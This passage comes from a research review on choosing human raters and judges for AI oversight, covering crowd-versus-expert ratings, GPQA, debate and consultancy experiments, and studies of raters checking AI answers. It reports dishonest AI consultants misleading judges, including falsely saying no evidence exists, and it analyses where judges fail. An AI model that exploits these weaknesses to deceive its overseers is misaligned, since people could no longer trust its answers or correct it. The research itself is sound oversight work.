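Translation gives a cleaner test, because in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers and professional translators rate the same material on the same scale. The texts came from a 2020 competition between translation systems, with about 1,400 passages from English into German and 2,000 from Chinese into English. For each language pair, the researchers compared ten sets of translations, two or three of them by people. All the raters were native speakers of the language they were reading, could see the surrounding document, and scored each passage from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect).

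The professionals ranked the two human translations from Chinese into English first and second. The crowd workers ranked them second and seventh, and gave first place to a machine system that the professionals ranked seventh. The rank correlation between the two lists is only about 0.3, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For English into German it is above 0.9, but the crowd workers still ranked two machine systems above a human translation that linguists had reworded to be less literal. The professionals ranked that translation third, ahead of every machine system. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers favour literal translations because these are easier to check.

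The professionals' scores also separated good and bad work more than the crowd's did. Their average scores for the German translations ran from 3.3 to 5.2, while the crowd's ran from 4.9 to 5.3. For the Chinese texts, several places in the crowd's ranking depended on a few hundredths of a point. Some of this is noise, since each passage had three professional ratings but only one from the crowd. But random noise doesn't explain why the crowd's scores were high as well as close together.

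A second pool of professionals then marked every error they found in the same translations, up to five per passage. A major error, such as a wrong meaning, cost five points, and most minor ones cost one. In German, the machine translations lost about three times as many points as the human ones. The ratio was more than four to one for mistranslated words and phrases, but about two to one for fluency, which covers grammar, spelling and punctuation. Any native speaker can notice a clumsy sentence, but noticing that a smooth sentence has the wrong meaning requires checking it closely against the original. Since the mach translations were weakest in accuracy, raters who mostly noticed fluency would tend to overrate them.

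The second pool's ranking almost exactly matched the first's, but the two were not fully independent, because both pools consisted of professional translators, who probably share ideas about what counts as a serious error. Being a translator or researcher was also not enough by itself. In the competition itself, the English-to-German judges were a mix of both, and they ranked the reworded human translation last of the ten. They rated on a scale from 0 to 100, with an average of less than one usable rating per passage. The rating method may explain as much of the disagreement as the choice of raters.

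Crowd workers are lenient in other languages too. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) cites a project covering 11 languages, in which crowd workers rated machine translations higher for both fluency and accuracy than professional translators did, and corrected very little when they could edit. That shows a bias towards accepting translations, but the closely spaced scores that Freitag and colleagues collected suggest that crowd workers also had trouble telling better translations from worse ones, which is harder to fix.

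### Questions an outsider can't look up

With enough time and a good translation for comparison, a crowd worker might come close to a professional translator, but in some fields time and reference material would not be enough. Specialists wrote GPQA's 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry so that a web search would not give away the answers. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that highly skilled people from outside the field got 34% right, although they spent more than half an hour on average and could use the web freely. Experts who had or were pursuing a PhD in the field got 65%, or 74% after a correction for mistakes discovered later.

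Random guessing among four options would score 25% on average, and the outsiders did only a little better despite having skill, time and a search engine. If everyone who didn't know an answer guessed at random, the outsiders knew about 12% of the answers and the experts about 53%.

GPQA was designed to produce this gap, so developers can't use its size to estimate how much better experts would be at ordinary scientific questions. The problem is worse for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that developers often use to test models. It contains only questions that both of the experts who checked them got right and most of the non-experts got wrong, so using it to show that experts do better would be circular. GPQA also asked people to find the answer themselves, while a rater usually sees an answer with an argument for it, which may be easier to assess.

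GPQA shows that there are questions bright, patient people can't answer just by reading up. Someone new to the subject can find the relevant facts by searching, but still has to recognise which ones apply and combine them correctly.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and three late-2025 AI models. Each scientist worked on papers in their own subfield and answered up to three questions about each criticism: whether it was correct, whether it mattered, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

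The study had no group of outsiders, so it can't show how much the scientists' knowledge improved their verdicts. But the AI models' mistakes suggest that outsiders would have struggled. Three types of failure accounted for most of the AI criticisms that the scientists called incorrect: misunderstanding the normal methods of a subfield, losing track of material across long papers and their supplements, and inflating minor issues. A patient generalist could find the overlooked material by searching the files. But she could only catch a mistake about methods if she knew that a procedure which looks suspicious is standard practice in, say, one branch of ecology. The AI reviewers also wrote well and quoted the paper and its code, so the mistaken criticism would probably have looked convincing.

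Kim and colleagues had a second scientist judge 908 of the criticisms independently. The two agreed on whether a criticism was correct 86% of the time. Kappa was only 0.28 because they accepted most criticisms, while Gwet's AC1 was 0.82. If both scientists rejected criticisms equally often, these figures imply that each rejected about 11% of them, and that when one rejected a criticism, the other also rejected it only a little more than a third of the time.

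That last number is the worrying one for AI oversight. A developer hires experts to find the outputs that are wrong, and two people from the right subfield usually disagreed on those outputs. Each time they disagreed, either at least one of them was mistaken or the criticism was too unclear to have a definite answer.

### When the experts are wrong

Because experts usually write the answer key, their mistakes tend to stay hidden. Snow and colleagues found one by accident. In their last task, workers read sentences containing the word "president" and chose whether it meant the head of a company, the president of the United States or the head of another country. The majority of ten workers matched the experts' key on all but one of 177 examples. The exception was a sentence about the Egyptian president visiting Libya, where the key labeled him the head of a company. Nine of the ten workers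 had rejected that label, and correcting it brought the crowd's score to 100%.

Pei and Jurgens found more errors when they reviewed 50 of their reading questions on which people had lost marks. In eight of them, the participants were right and the answer key was wrong. Crowd workers had written that key too, so this isn't evidence against experts, but any key can be checked this way. When many independent raters agree on an answer that differs from the key, somebody should recheck the question. This works only for questions that most of the raters can answer. If nine out of ten outsiders voted against the key on a GPQA question, it would usually be because they had fallen for the same tempting wrong answer.

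Experts also differ in how strictly they grade. Among the six professional translators who marked errors in the Chinese texts, the strictest deducted 6.3 points per passage and the most lenient 3.5, though some of the difference may be because they worked partly on different documents. The two pools of professionals agreed closely about which systems were best, but their scores on individual passages had a correlation of only about 0.5. System comparisons average out much of the noise over thousands of ratings, but a developer who trains a model on verdicts about single answers has to rely on the much noisier individual ratings.

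The journ
al reviewers in the study by Kim and colleagues were also experts, yet the scientists who checked their work judged 8% of the criticisms from each paper's best reviewer to be incorrect, and 21% of those from its worst. The same scientists had chosen which reviewer was best and which was worst, so their choices account for part of the gap. Reviewers also noticed different things. On average, only about a quarter of one reviewer's criticisms also appeared in another's review of the same paper.

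Overall verdicts can be even less stable. Kim and colleagues cite experiments in 2014 and 2021 at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, where the organisers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Both times, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other had accepted. A developer who used one committee's decisions as ground truth would have judged an equally qualified committee to be a poor rater.

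### What makes the difference?

Much of this variation depends on where raters can get the information they need to answer a question. In the headline, word-sense and reading tasks, it was on the page or known to anyone who speaks the language. GPQA questions required knowledge that takes years of study to acquire. Most questions about an AI's work fall somewhere between. A generalist who has time and knows where to look can check whether a quotation is accurate, a law is still in force or a program runs, even though these seem like questions for a specialist.

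It matters just as much whether a rater can tell that there is something to look up. A reader will notice a garbled sentence, but nothing prompts her to check a mistranslation that reads fluently. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that the studies supporting the use of crowd workers to judge translation tested older, worse systems, and may not apply to newer ones. As a system improves, its obvious errors disappear first, and more of the remaining errors are ones that only a trained rater notices.

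The same warning applies to the encouraging results from 2008, which show that crowds can label everyday language well, for example by deciding which meaning of "president" a sentence uses. Developers today rarely need such labels. They need people to judge long, polished answers from a model that makes few elementary mistakes. Results from weak models and easy labels probably overstate how well untrained raters would judge those answers.

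Sometimes experts do better more because they read carefully than because they know more. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate machine-written text, cites a study of German summaries by Iskender and colleagues, who found that crowd workers could judge most aspects of a summary acceptably but had great difficulty judging whether it repeated itself and whether it was useful. Noticing repetition takes no special knowledge, but the rater has to read the whole summary and remember it, and a crowd worker who is paid by the item has little reason to. In such cases, better pay or a limit on speed might achieve as much as hiring experts.

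When labels record opinions, it isn't clear what would make one rater better than another. Pei and Jurgens also had 262 people rate how offensive 1,500 Reddit comments were, and 506 people rate the politeness of work emails. Education made no significant difference to the offensiveness ratings, but Black participants rated the comments as more offensive than other groups did. People with degrees rated the emails as slightly less polite, by about 0.14 points on a five-point scale. None of these raters was mistaken, and a credential would not have made anyone's rating more correct. For such labels, a developer has to decide whose opinions she wants and then recruit enough of those people.

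Scientific judgments can be partly opinion too. The scientists recruited by Kim and colleagues agreed 86% of the time on whether a criticism was correct, but only 60% of the time on whether it was significant, marginal or not worth making. Part of that drop comes from having three options instead of two, but the scientists also disagreed about what matters in a paper, and more knowledge wouldn't necessarily resolve that.

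Clearer instructions sometimes raise agreement among both students and crowd workers. For one of their 14 tasks, deciding whether a text was about an adversary's domestic politics, Nakamura and colleagues tightened the definitions and added guidance on mixed cases. Agreement among the three students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha. Among crowd workers judging 20 of the same texts, it rose from 0.05 to 0.36, above the students' starting level. On two other tasks, the researchers had subject specialists label some of the texts and found no sign that the specialists disagreed with the students more than the students disagreed among themselves.

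Expertise is still useful for such tasks, because somebody has to write the rules. When Nakamura and colleagues later needed a better definition of climate change as a security issue, one of them first read the scholarly literature on the concept. An expert who spends a week writing good instructions may therefore improve more labels than she could produce in that week, if the rules can capture what she knows. Rules can capture a definition, but it is much harder to write down everything that lets an ecologist see that an odd-looking method is normal.

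A single AI answer often raises all these kinds of question. If a model advises a patient about a new medicine, a careful generalist can check whether it quotes the leaflet correctly, a pharmacist may be the only person to notice that it missed a drug interaction, and the patient can best judge whether the tone is reassuring. One overall score from one kind of rater mixes these judgments together. Kim and colleagues kept correctness, significance and evidence separate, and the summaries in German show that crowd workers can be adequate for some qualities of a text and poor for others. Developers who divide their rating forms in the same way can send each question to the cheapest people able to answer it and reserve experts for errors that nobody else would see.

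## What do debate and consultancy experiments show about who judges well?

A debate judge gets help finding errors that a crowd worker rating a translation doesn't, because each debater has a reason to point out the other's mistakes. If that help can replace knowledge of the field, developers could choose judges for how well they weigh arguments and use far fewer specialists. Several experiments have measured how often judges of debates and consultancies pick the right answer. But most of those with human judges created "non-experts" by not letting them read the story the questions were about, which isn't the same as lacking a specialist's training.

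### Hiding the story from the judge

The questions come from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used them in the following way:

1. The researchers choose a science fiction story of about 28,000 characters and a hard question about it, with one right answer and one tempting wrong answer. A question is hard if most people who had 45 seconds with the story got it wrong, while everyone with unlimited time got it right.
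2. Two debaters read the story. Chance decides which answer each of them has to defend.
3. The judge sees the question and both answers, but not the story, and says how likely she thinks each answer is.
4. The debaters write their opening statements at the same time. Each has 750 characters, of which up to 250 can be quotations. Software marks the quotations as genuine, but the judge can't see what the debaters left out.
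5. The judge comments, asks questions and updates her probabilities. She then either ends the debate or pays a small penalty for another round.

A consultant also reads the story, and gets twice as much space as a debater.

Because the stories are fiction, judges can't know the answers beforehand. In 91% of the debates, they began with a probability between 45% and 55%, so nearly all their accuracy above chance came from the debate. This makes the experiment clean, but the judges are unusual non-experts because they could catch up with the debaters in about half an hour by reading the story.

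One question was why a Russian spy called Pashkov sold small arms to some Cubans. A debater quoted Pashkov telling them, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." Any adult can see what that line suggests once it's pointed out, but a sentence from a chemistry paper may mean nothing to an outsider, even if she knows the quotation is genuine. Debaters typically needed to reveal only 3.5% of the story, and Michael and colleagues suspect that a few quotations can't convey some kinds of knowledge, such as an expert's trained intuition or a pattern learned from thousands of cases. Their design tests how well a judge copes with missing information, but it provides little evidence about how she would cope without an expert's years of training.

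### Debates between people

Parrish and colleagues had already run two experiments with debates on QuALITY questions in 2022 and found no significant gain in judges' accuracy. According to Michael and colleagues, those judges could skim the whole story for 90 seconds, and the debaters exchanged at most one rebuttal. The judges may have learned more from skimming than from the arguments, or the debaters may have taken less care because they knew nobody would question them further. Michael and colleagues changed both features and let judges ask questions, so their better results don't show which change mattered.

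The judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Some questions were ambiguous or had a faulty answer key, so the researchers estimated that the highest achievable accuracy was about 92.5%. Judges usually did well when a consultant was honest, but dishonest consultants deceived them 40% of the time. The ten-point gap between debate and consultancy is barely statistically significant. Practice may also explain part of it, because the researchers added consultancy several months after the debates began, when the judges were already experienced at judging debates.

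Each judge's score depended on her confidence as well as her verdict:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the judge's final probability for the right answer, and t is the number of times she asked for another round. A judge who puts 90% on the right answer loses 0.15 points, while one who puts 90% on the wrong answer loses 3.32. Saying 50% at the start and stopping loses 1 point. Judges lost an average of 0.89 points in debates and 1.24 in consultancies, so in consultancies they would have scored better by saying 50% and stopping at the start. In debates, too, they were overconfident when they felt surest, as verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time.

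All 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debating team, each with at least a year of competitive debating. Six were members of the research team, three of whom also had at least a year of competitive debating. The last was a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal reasoning and argumentation. The participants were not experts on the stories, but most had far more training in argument than an ordinary rater.

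They also had a lot of practice. They saw the right answer after every session and met regularly to discuss what had gone wrong. Some of what they learned was specific to the task, such as asking a lone consultant to extend a quotation, or making their own case for the opposite answer to see whether he could disprove it. Raters without this training and feedback might do worse than 84%, but the experiment had no novice group, so we can't tell by how much.

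### Were some judges far better than others?

Two of the judges in this experiment decided 36 debates between them and got every one right. They looked like candidates for the "superjudges" that Irving and Askell hoped researchers might find.

Suppose each of the best judges decided 18 debates. A judge with a true accuracy of 84% would get all 18 right about 4% of the time (0.84¹⁸ ≈ 0.04). A perfect record would be impressive from a judge named in advance, but the researchers identified the best judges afterwards. With 154 debates, at most eight judges could have decided 18 each. If there were eight, all with 84% accuracy, there was a 30% chance that at least one would have a perfect record and about a 4% chance that at least two would.

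Luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain both records, but a modest difference in skill would be enough to make them plausible. A judge with a true accuracy of 90% gets 18 out of 18 right about 15% of the time. Michael and colleagues also report that the top half of their judges each judged at least 90% of their debates correctly. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a judge with a true accuracy of 84% has an even chance of getting at least nine out of ten right.

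A statistical model in the paper's appendix gives a better estimate of how much judges really differ. It uses log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the chance of a right verdict. For debates between people, the average is 1.8 and the variance between judges is 0.2. In terms of accuracy, a typical judge is right 86% of the time, and about two-thirds of judges fall between 79% and 90%. That difference is useful, but it doesn't suggest that only a small group of people can judge well.

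Judges seem to differ more when nobody argues against the consultant. The same model implies a range of about 60% to 86% when the consultant is a person, and 52% to 97% when it is GPT-4. These figures are rough, since the researchers ran only 76 consultancies with GPT-4. But the pattern is plausible, because an opponent in a debate does some of the checking that a careful judge would otherwise have to do. If so, developers have more to gain from selecting good judges for consultancy than for debate.

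### Paid judges and AI debaters

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) kept the hidden story but replaced the human debaters with AI models. They recruited 30 judges through Pareto, a platform that finds annotators by referral, trained them, and kept the 21 who agreed most with other judges and explained their verdicts well. They didn't select judges for accuracy, because they wanted a method that works without an answer key.

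In the main test, each judge received 47 questions over four weeks. The strongest debaters were copies of GPT-4 Turbo that wrote 16 versions of each argument and used the most persuasive. Judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, while people who can read the whole story get about 89% right on a similar set of questions. Debate therefore improved accuracy nearly as much as reading the story would. If the ceiling is 92.5%, as Michael and colleagues estimated, debate provided about 86% of the possible improvement.

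The same judges were equally accurate whether they could question the debaters between rounds or only read a finished transcript, so skill at asking questions seems to matter little once two debaters are questioning each other. The judges also had a good sense of when they were right. In debates they only read, they were at least 75% confident on about two-thirds of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right. A developer could accept those verdicts and send the remaining third of the questions to someone else.

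Khan and colleagues found that judges' accuracy varied less in debate than in consultancy, mainly because judges differed in how they handled dishonest consultants. Chance explains part of this difference. Each judge decided roughly 23 debates and 23 consultancies, so even equally skilled judges' scores would have a standard deviation of about 7 points in debate and 9 in consultancy. Still, the finding agrees with the model that Michael and colleagues fitted to a different group of people.

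The experiment doesn't show whether the filter worked, because the nine people it removed didn't take part in the main test. Choosing people who agree with each other could favour people who make the same mistakes as well as good judges. A fair test would have kept everyone in the main test and checked whether the filter predicted their accuracy.

Comparing the two experiments gives no reason to think that judges need a background in competitive debating. In the earlier one, a group made up largely of university debaters judged debates between copies of GPT-4 and was right 78% of the time. Khan and colleagues used annotators from a commercial platform. In all the trials before their main test, including one with the same version of GPT-4, annotators who read finished debates were right between 86% and 92% of the time. The comparison is loose because the questions, instructions and number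 of rounds differed.

### What judges got wrong

Both teams read the sessions in which a judge chose the wrong answer and recorded the causes, of which a session could have several. In debates, the most common problem was that the honest debater failed to use good evidence. This contributed to 46% of the mistakes in the experiment by Michael and colleagues and 67% in the one by Khan and colleagues. Choosing a different judge would not have fixed this directly, although a sharper judge might have asked for the missing evidence.

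The judges' own mistakes were mostly lapses of attention. Michael and colleagues found that in 38% of the wrong debate verdicts, the judge had overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater. In Khan and colleagues' study, misreading or overlooking something contributed to 25% of wrong verdicts, and an invalid logical step to only 2%. The researchers used their own judgment to classify the mistakes, and the numbers are small (Michael and colleagues had only about 24 wrong debate verdicts). But crowd workers showed the same weakness when they barely read the stories they were rating. If inattention is the main problem, careful reading may matter more in a judge than skill at logic puzzles.

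Some judges also ended debates too early. In a third of the mistaken debates that Michael and colleagues examined, the judge stopped after a single round or immediately after changing her mind, so nobody could answer the argument that persuaded her. A developer can prevent this by requiring another round, whoever the judge is.

Lone consultants caused different mistakes. Khan and colleagues found that in 74% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Often the judge had asked for it, but the consultant replied that the story contained none, and the judge couldn't tell whether that was true.

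A specialist would often know what evidence should exist. For example, a doctor who hears only the case for a drug will ask about the usual side effects and notice an evasive reply. Domain knowledge might therefore help more in consultancy than in debate. The hidden-story experiments can't test this because none of their judges had such knowledge.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges of a fictional story begin neutral, but specialists often have prior views, as do members of the public on controversial subjects. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited judges who disagreed about COVID-19. From a survey of 650 Americans, they chose 34 people with mainstream scientific views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work.

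The judges decided whether claims were true, such as whether men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure to the virus. The right answers came from a dataset that experts had checked against scientific articles. Each judge gave a first verdict, read three rounds of argument from GPT-4o, and then gave a final verdict. GPT-4o could cite both reliable and unreliable websites. The table shows how many verdicts were right.

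| Judges' views | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64% | 71% | 63% | 56% |
| Sceptical | 62% | 69% | 59% | 64% |

Holding mainstream views hardly helped people judge the claims at first. Someone can believe that vaccines work without knowing anything about antibody levels, so a developer who screened raters for belief in the scientific consensus would not be selecting for knowledge of the field.

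Debate improved both groups by about seven points. Consultancy seemed to help sceptics and harm judges with mainstream views, apparently because sceptics gave in less easily. Rahman and colleagues' figures imply that mainstream judges ended up siding with the consultant in 78% of sessions and sceptics in 67%. The gap was widest when a judge began with the right answer and a consultant argued for the wrong one. Mainstream judges then abandoned the right answer about 60% of the time, and sceptics about 39%.

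People who distrust official advice may also distrust a confident AI, which would protect them when the AI is wrong. But the difference between the two groups in how much debate outperformed consultancy could be due to chance (p = 0.13), so this explanation still needs testing and doesn't justify recruiting raters who distrust official advice.

The comparison between debate and consultancy is also flawed because the debate judges were a selected group with more practice. All 68 people did the consultancies first, and the researchers then invited 51 of them to judge debates, choosing those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Some of debate's ten-point advantage (70% against 60% overall) may therefore come from the judges rather than the format. The debate judges' first guesses were only about two points better than those in the consultancies, so they don't seem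 to have known much more about COVID-19, but they may still have been better at weighing arguments. Comparing the same 51 people's results in both formats would remove the effect of selection, though not of practice.

### When nothing is hidden

A specialist may understand more of a chemical argument than a layperson who reads the same text. Experiments that give the judge and the debaters the same information come closer to this situation. The two described here used AI models as judges, so they are only indirect evidence about people.

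Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested four AI judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and graduate-level science. Gemini 1.5 Pro did all the arguing. Across the tasks, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. When the researchers hid an article from the judge, debate usually also beat letting the judge answer without help. But every judge did better still when it could read the article itself, so debate conveyed only some of the missing information.

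On the text-only tasks where nothing was hidden, the results depended on the judge:

- Gemma 7B, the weakest model, did better alone than after reading a debate.
- GPT-3.5 did slightly better with debate.
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging copies of itself, did worse with debate.

This looks a little like the threshold that Irving and Askell imagined, below which a judge can't use the arguments well enough to benefit. Khan and colleagues saw a similar pattern when AI models judged debates about stories hidden from them, with stronger judges gaining more from debate than weaker ones. But a stronger model usually knows more and also reasons better, so these comparisons can't separate the effects of knowledge and reasoning, which a developer choosing human judges wants to do.

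*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) looked more closely at how judges use criticism. A strong model solved programming problems or abstract visual puzzles and argued for its solution. In the debate version, a second copy of the model acted as critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model from the same family saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers scored these judgements using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

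Adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and made no detectable difference for the other two. In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's claims without checking them. For one of these judges, the share of correct verdicts that rested on its own checking fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate. Because both problems occurred in the same two pairs, the experiment can't show whether either one alone would have prevented the improvement.

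If people behave in the same way, a judge needs enough knowledge to check a critic's claims and enough discipline to do it. An expert who already judges as well as the critic would gain little from the debate, while a generalist might gain a lot if she can check the objections. For example, if a critic says that a program fails on an empty list, she can run it and see, but she may only be able to repeat a critic's claim that a catalyst would decompose at a certain temperature.

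Elasky and colleagues also found that one critique was as useful as a longer exchange. For human judges, that could mean much less reading per verdict, which matters most when they are expensive specialists.

### An experiment that would separate knowledge from reasoning

None of these five studies set out to compare human judges by field knowledge or debating experience. Debate researchers have a practical reason to avoid experts, because a judge who already knows the answer doesn't need the debate. For future work, Michael and colleagues recommend recruiting skilled judges from outside the field who ideally know as little as possible about the topic. That is sensible for testing whether debate works, but it leaves open whether experts would judge better.

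An experiment could separate the effects of domain knowledge and reasoning skill by making every participant an expert on half the questions. Suppose researchers recruit 50 organic chemists and 50 programmers, and give them all a reasoning test that requires no knowledge of either field. Each person then judges ten debates about chemistry and ten about software. The researchers can measure the value of knowledge by comparing how accurately each person judges inside and outside her own field, since her patience, pay and reasoning skill are the same in both. Including both professions balances out any difference in difficulty between the two sets of questions. To measure the value of reasoning skill, the researchers can compare the accuracy of people with high and low test scores.

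The most interesting result would be whether good reasoners need knowledge less than poor reasoners do. Statisticians call this an interaction, and it takes more data to detect than a simple difference. If judges are right about 80% of the time and the benefit of knowledge differs by 10 points between good and poor reasoners, the number of verdicts needed in each of the four groups is roughly

n = 7.85 × 4 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.10² ≈ 500

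The four groups are good and poor reasoners, each judging inside and outside their own field. A hundred people judging 20 debates each would supply the 2,000 verdicts required, though somewhat more people would be needed if some debates are much harder than others. Judges in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues took 11 minutes per session, and at that rate 2,000 verdicts would take about 370 hours. Khan and colleagues used more than a thousand hours of judges' time, so the cost isn't prohibitive, although chemists charge more than most annotators.

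The answer key would have to be based on evidence other than either profession's opinions, such as unpublished laboratory results and the results of running the programs. Everyone should have the same time limit, tools and practice. To avoid restriction of range, the researchers should also include people from neither field whose reasoning scores vary widely.

A second set of questions should use open consultancy, where no opponent challenges the AI. If experts do much better than outsiders in consultancy but only slightly better in debates, debate can give outsiders most of the knowledge they lack, and developers could use them as judges. If experts keep a large lead in both formats, good arguments don't make up for a lack of training in the subject. If debate helps strong reasoners but misleads weak ones, developers would need to test judges' reasoning before choosing them.

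Judges should also give a probability before they read any arguments. Without that, an expert who learned from the debate would look the same as one who knew the answer all along. The starting probabilities would show how often experts start out confidently wrong, and whether they are then slower than outsiders to change their minds.

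## Does background knowledge help people check an AI's own answer?

In open consultancy, no opponent points out the AI's mistakes, so the rater has to find them herself. She also has good reason to trust the AI, because it is usually right. Raters who know the field would presumably reject more of its wrong answers.

### Answering what you know and trusting the AI with the rest

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes an early sandwiching experiment. People answered multiple-choice questions with and without a chatbot that was often wrong. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions from school to professional level. The others came from QuALITY, a set of questions about stories that were too long to read in the five minutes allowed.

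| Questions | People alone | Model alone (best method) | People with the model | Experts (published estimates) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57% | 66% | 75% | 90% |
| QuALITY | 49% | 67% | 77% | 94% |

People who chatted with the model did better than either people or the model alone. But these averages cover only four people per task, because Bowman and colleagues had excluded a fifth person from each group for being too good at the task. Without help, the two excluded people scored 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY. Excluding them suited the study, which wanted participants who lacked something the model could supply, but a developer looking for raters would have wanted to hire them both.

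The participants found it useful to ask the model for facts and definitions before asking the question itself, or to clear its memory and ask separately whether each option was true or false. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the transcripts and suggest a simpler explanation for the MMLU result, which is that people may often have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. People sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong, and they did best when they sent none.

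The message counts are inconclusive because people talk longer about hard questions, but a rough calculation shows that the explanation is plausible. Someone who knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest among four options would score 57%, as the participants did alone. The model was also right 57% of the time when the researchers simply asked it the questions. If someone relied on the model only for the questions she didn't know, and it did equally well on those, she would score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 75%, almost exactly what people scored with its help. The model probably did worse on questions that people found hard, so cross-examination may have helped somewhat.

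Background knowledge matters a lot in this strategy, but the rater never has to judge whether the AI's argument is sound. The benefit shrinks as models learn what only the rater used to know.

The strategy can't explain the QuALITY result, because nobody knew the stories beforehand and Recchia and colleagues found no link between messages and accuracy on those questions. People asked the model for quotations and looked them up in the text, so they needed access to a reliable source more than they needed expertise.

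### Subjects that the raters didn't know

Recchia and colleagues then tested people on subjects they were unlikely to know: contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people each discussed four two-option questions with a chatbot that was right 75% of the time when asked directly. Their average accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, still below the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer. Final accuracy was 73% for the half who also saw the chatbot's arguments for both options and 69% for the other half.

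The main experiment gave raters much more time. The researchers hired 106 British freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks, in four steps:

1. The freelancer reads a question with two possible answers and says how likely she thinks each one is.
2. She reads GPT-4's answer and explanation, knowing that the AI is right most of the time but not always, and updates her probabilities.
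3. She researches the question online for about 20 minutes, without using any other AI.
4. She gives her final probabilities.

Half the freelancers also received six AI-written suggestions for what to look up. One question asked which of two Lojban sentences better translated "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The suggestions included looking up the two words that differed between the sentences.

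GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, or 75%. The freelancers averaged 74% without GPT-4's suggestions and 73% with them. Each was asked to do about 16 hours of research in total, yet on average they were no more accurate than someone who accepted every GPT-4 answer would have been.

Doing research made the freelancers more confident even in GPT-4's wrong answers, though less than in its right ones. Their notes show how this happened. One freelancer judged a piece of evidence admissible because it seemed to meet several exceptions to the hearsay rule, and she saw nothing in favour of the other answer. Others wrote that they sided with the AI because they had found nothing to contradict it. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes.

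Lack of knowledge probably made the bias worse. An outsider who finds no objection to an answer can't easily tell whether none exists or she looked in the wrong place. The AI's suggestions often didn't help. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, specialists thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

### Did experience make a difference?

Some of the freelancers had relevant experience. Recchia and colleagues asked whether they had worked or trained in medicine or law, and whether they had ever learned a constructed language. None of these predicted how much probability they gave to the right answers (p ≥ 0.26), but the test was too weak for this result to count as evidence against hiring experts.

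The main problem is how the statistical model used the answers. In simplified form, it was:

log-odds of the right answer = group and time effects + medical experience + legal experience + language experience + native-level English + differences between people and questions

The model estimates a single effect of medical experience across all subjects, including surgery, law and Lojban. Testing whether people with medical experience do better on surgery questions would require an interaction between experience and subject. Suppose medical experience improved accuracy on surgery questions by 10 percentage points and had no effect on other questions. If a quarter of the questions were about surgery, the average improvement would be only 2.5 points.

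Few participants also had relevant experience. According to an extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), of the 116 participants, ten of whom worked without AI, only 16 had medical experience, 10 had legal experience and 3 had learned a constructed language. The medical group could include students and people who had never seen an operation, and knowing Esperanto doesn't let someone read Lojban. We therefore can't tell from the experiment how well surgeons would have checked the surgery answers.

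In the same model, questions differed far more than raters, with a standard deviation of 0.85 between questions and 0.29 between people, both in log-odds. If a typical rater assigned a 77% probability to the right answer on a typical question, about two-thirds of raters would fall between 71% and 82% on that question. A typical rater's probability would range from 59% to 89% across about two-thirds of questions. These figures describe stated probabilities, so some of the difference between people may reflect how readily they chose extreme values on the slider.

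The accuracy scores support the same conclusion. Their standard deviation was 4 points among freelancers without the suggestions and 6 points among those with them. If all 48 questions had been equally hard and every rater had a true accuracy of 74%, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of √(0.74 × 0.26 / 48), or 6.3 points.

The questions weren't equally hard, which lowers the standard deviation expected from chance. Suppose every rater had a 90% chance of being right when GPT-4 was right and a 25% chance when it was wrong. Their average would still be about 74%, but chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 4.9 points. The observed spread therefore makes large, lasting differences between raters unlikely, though it doesn't rule out small ones.

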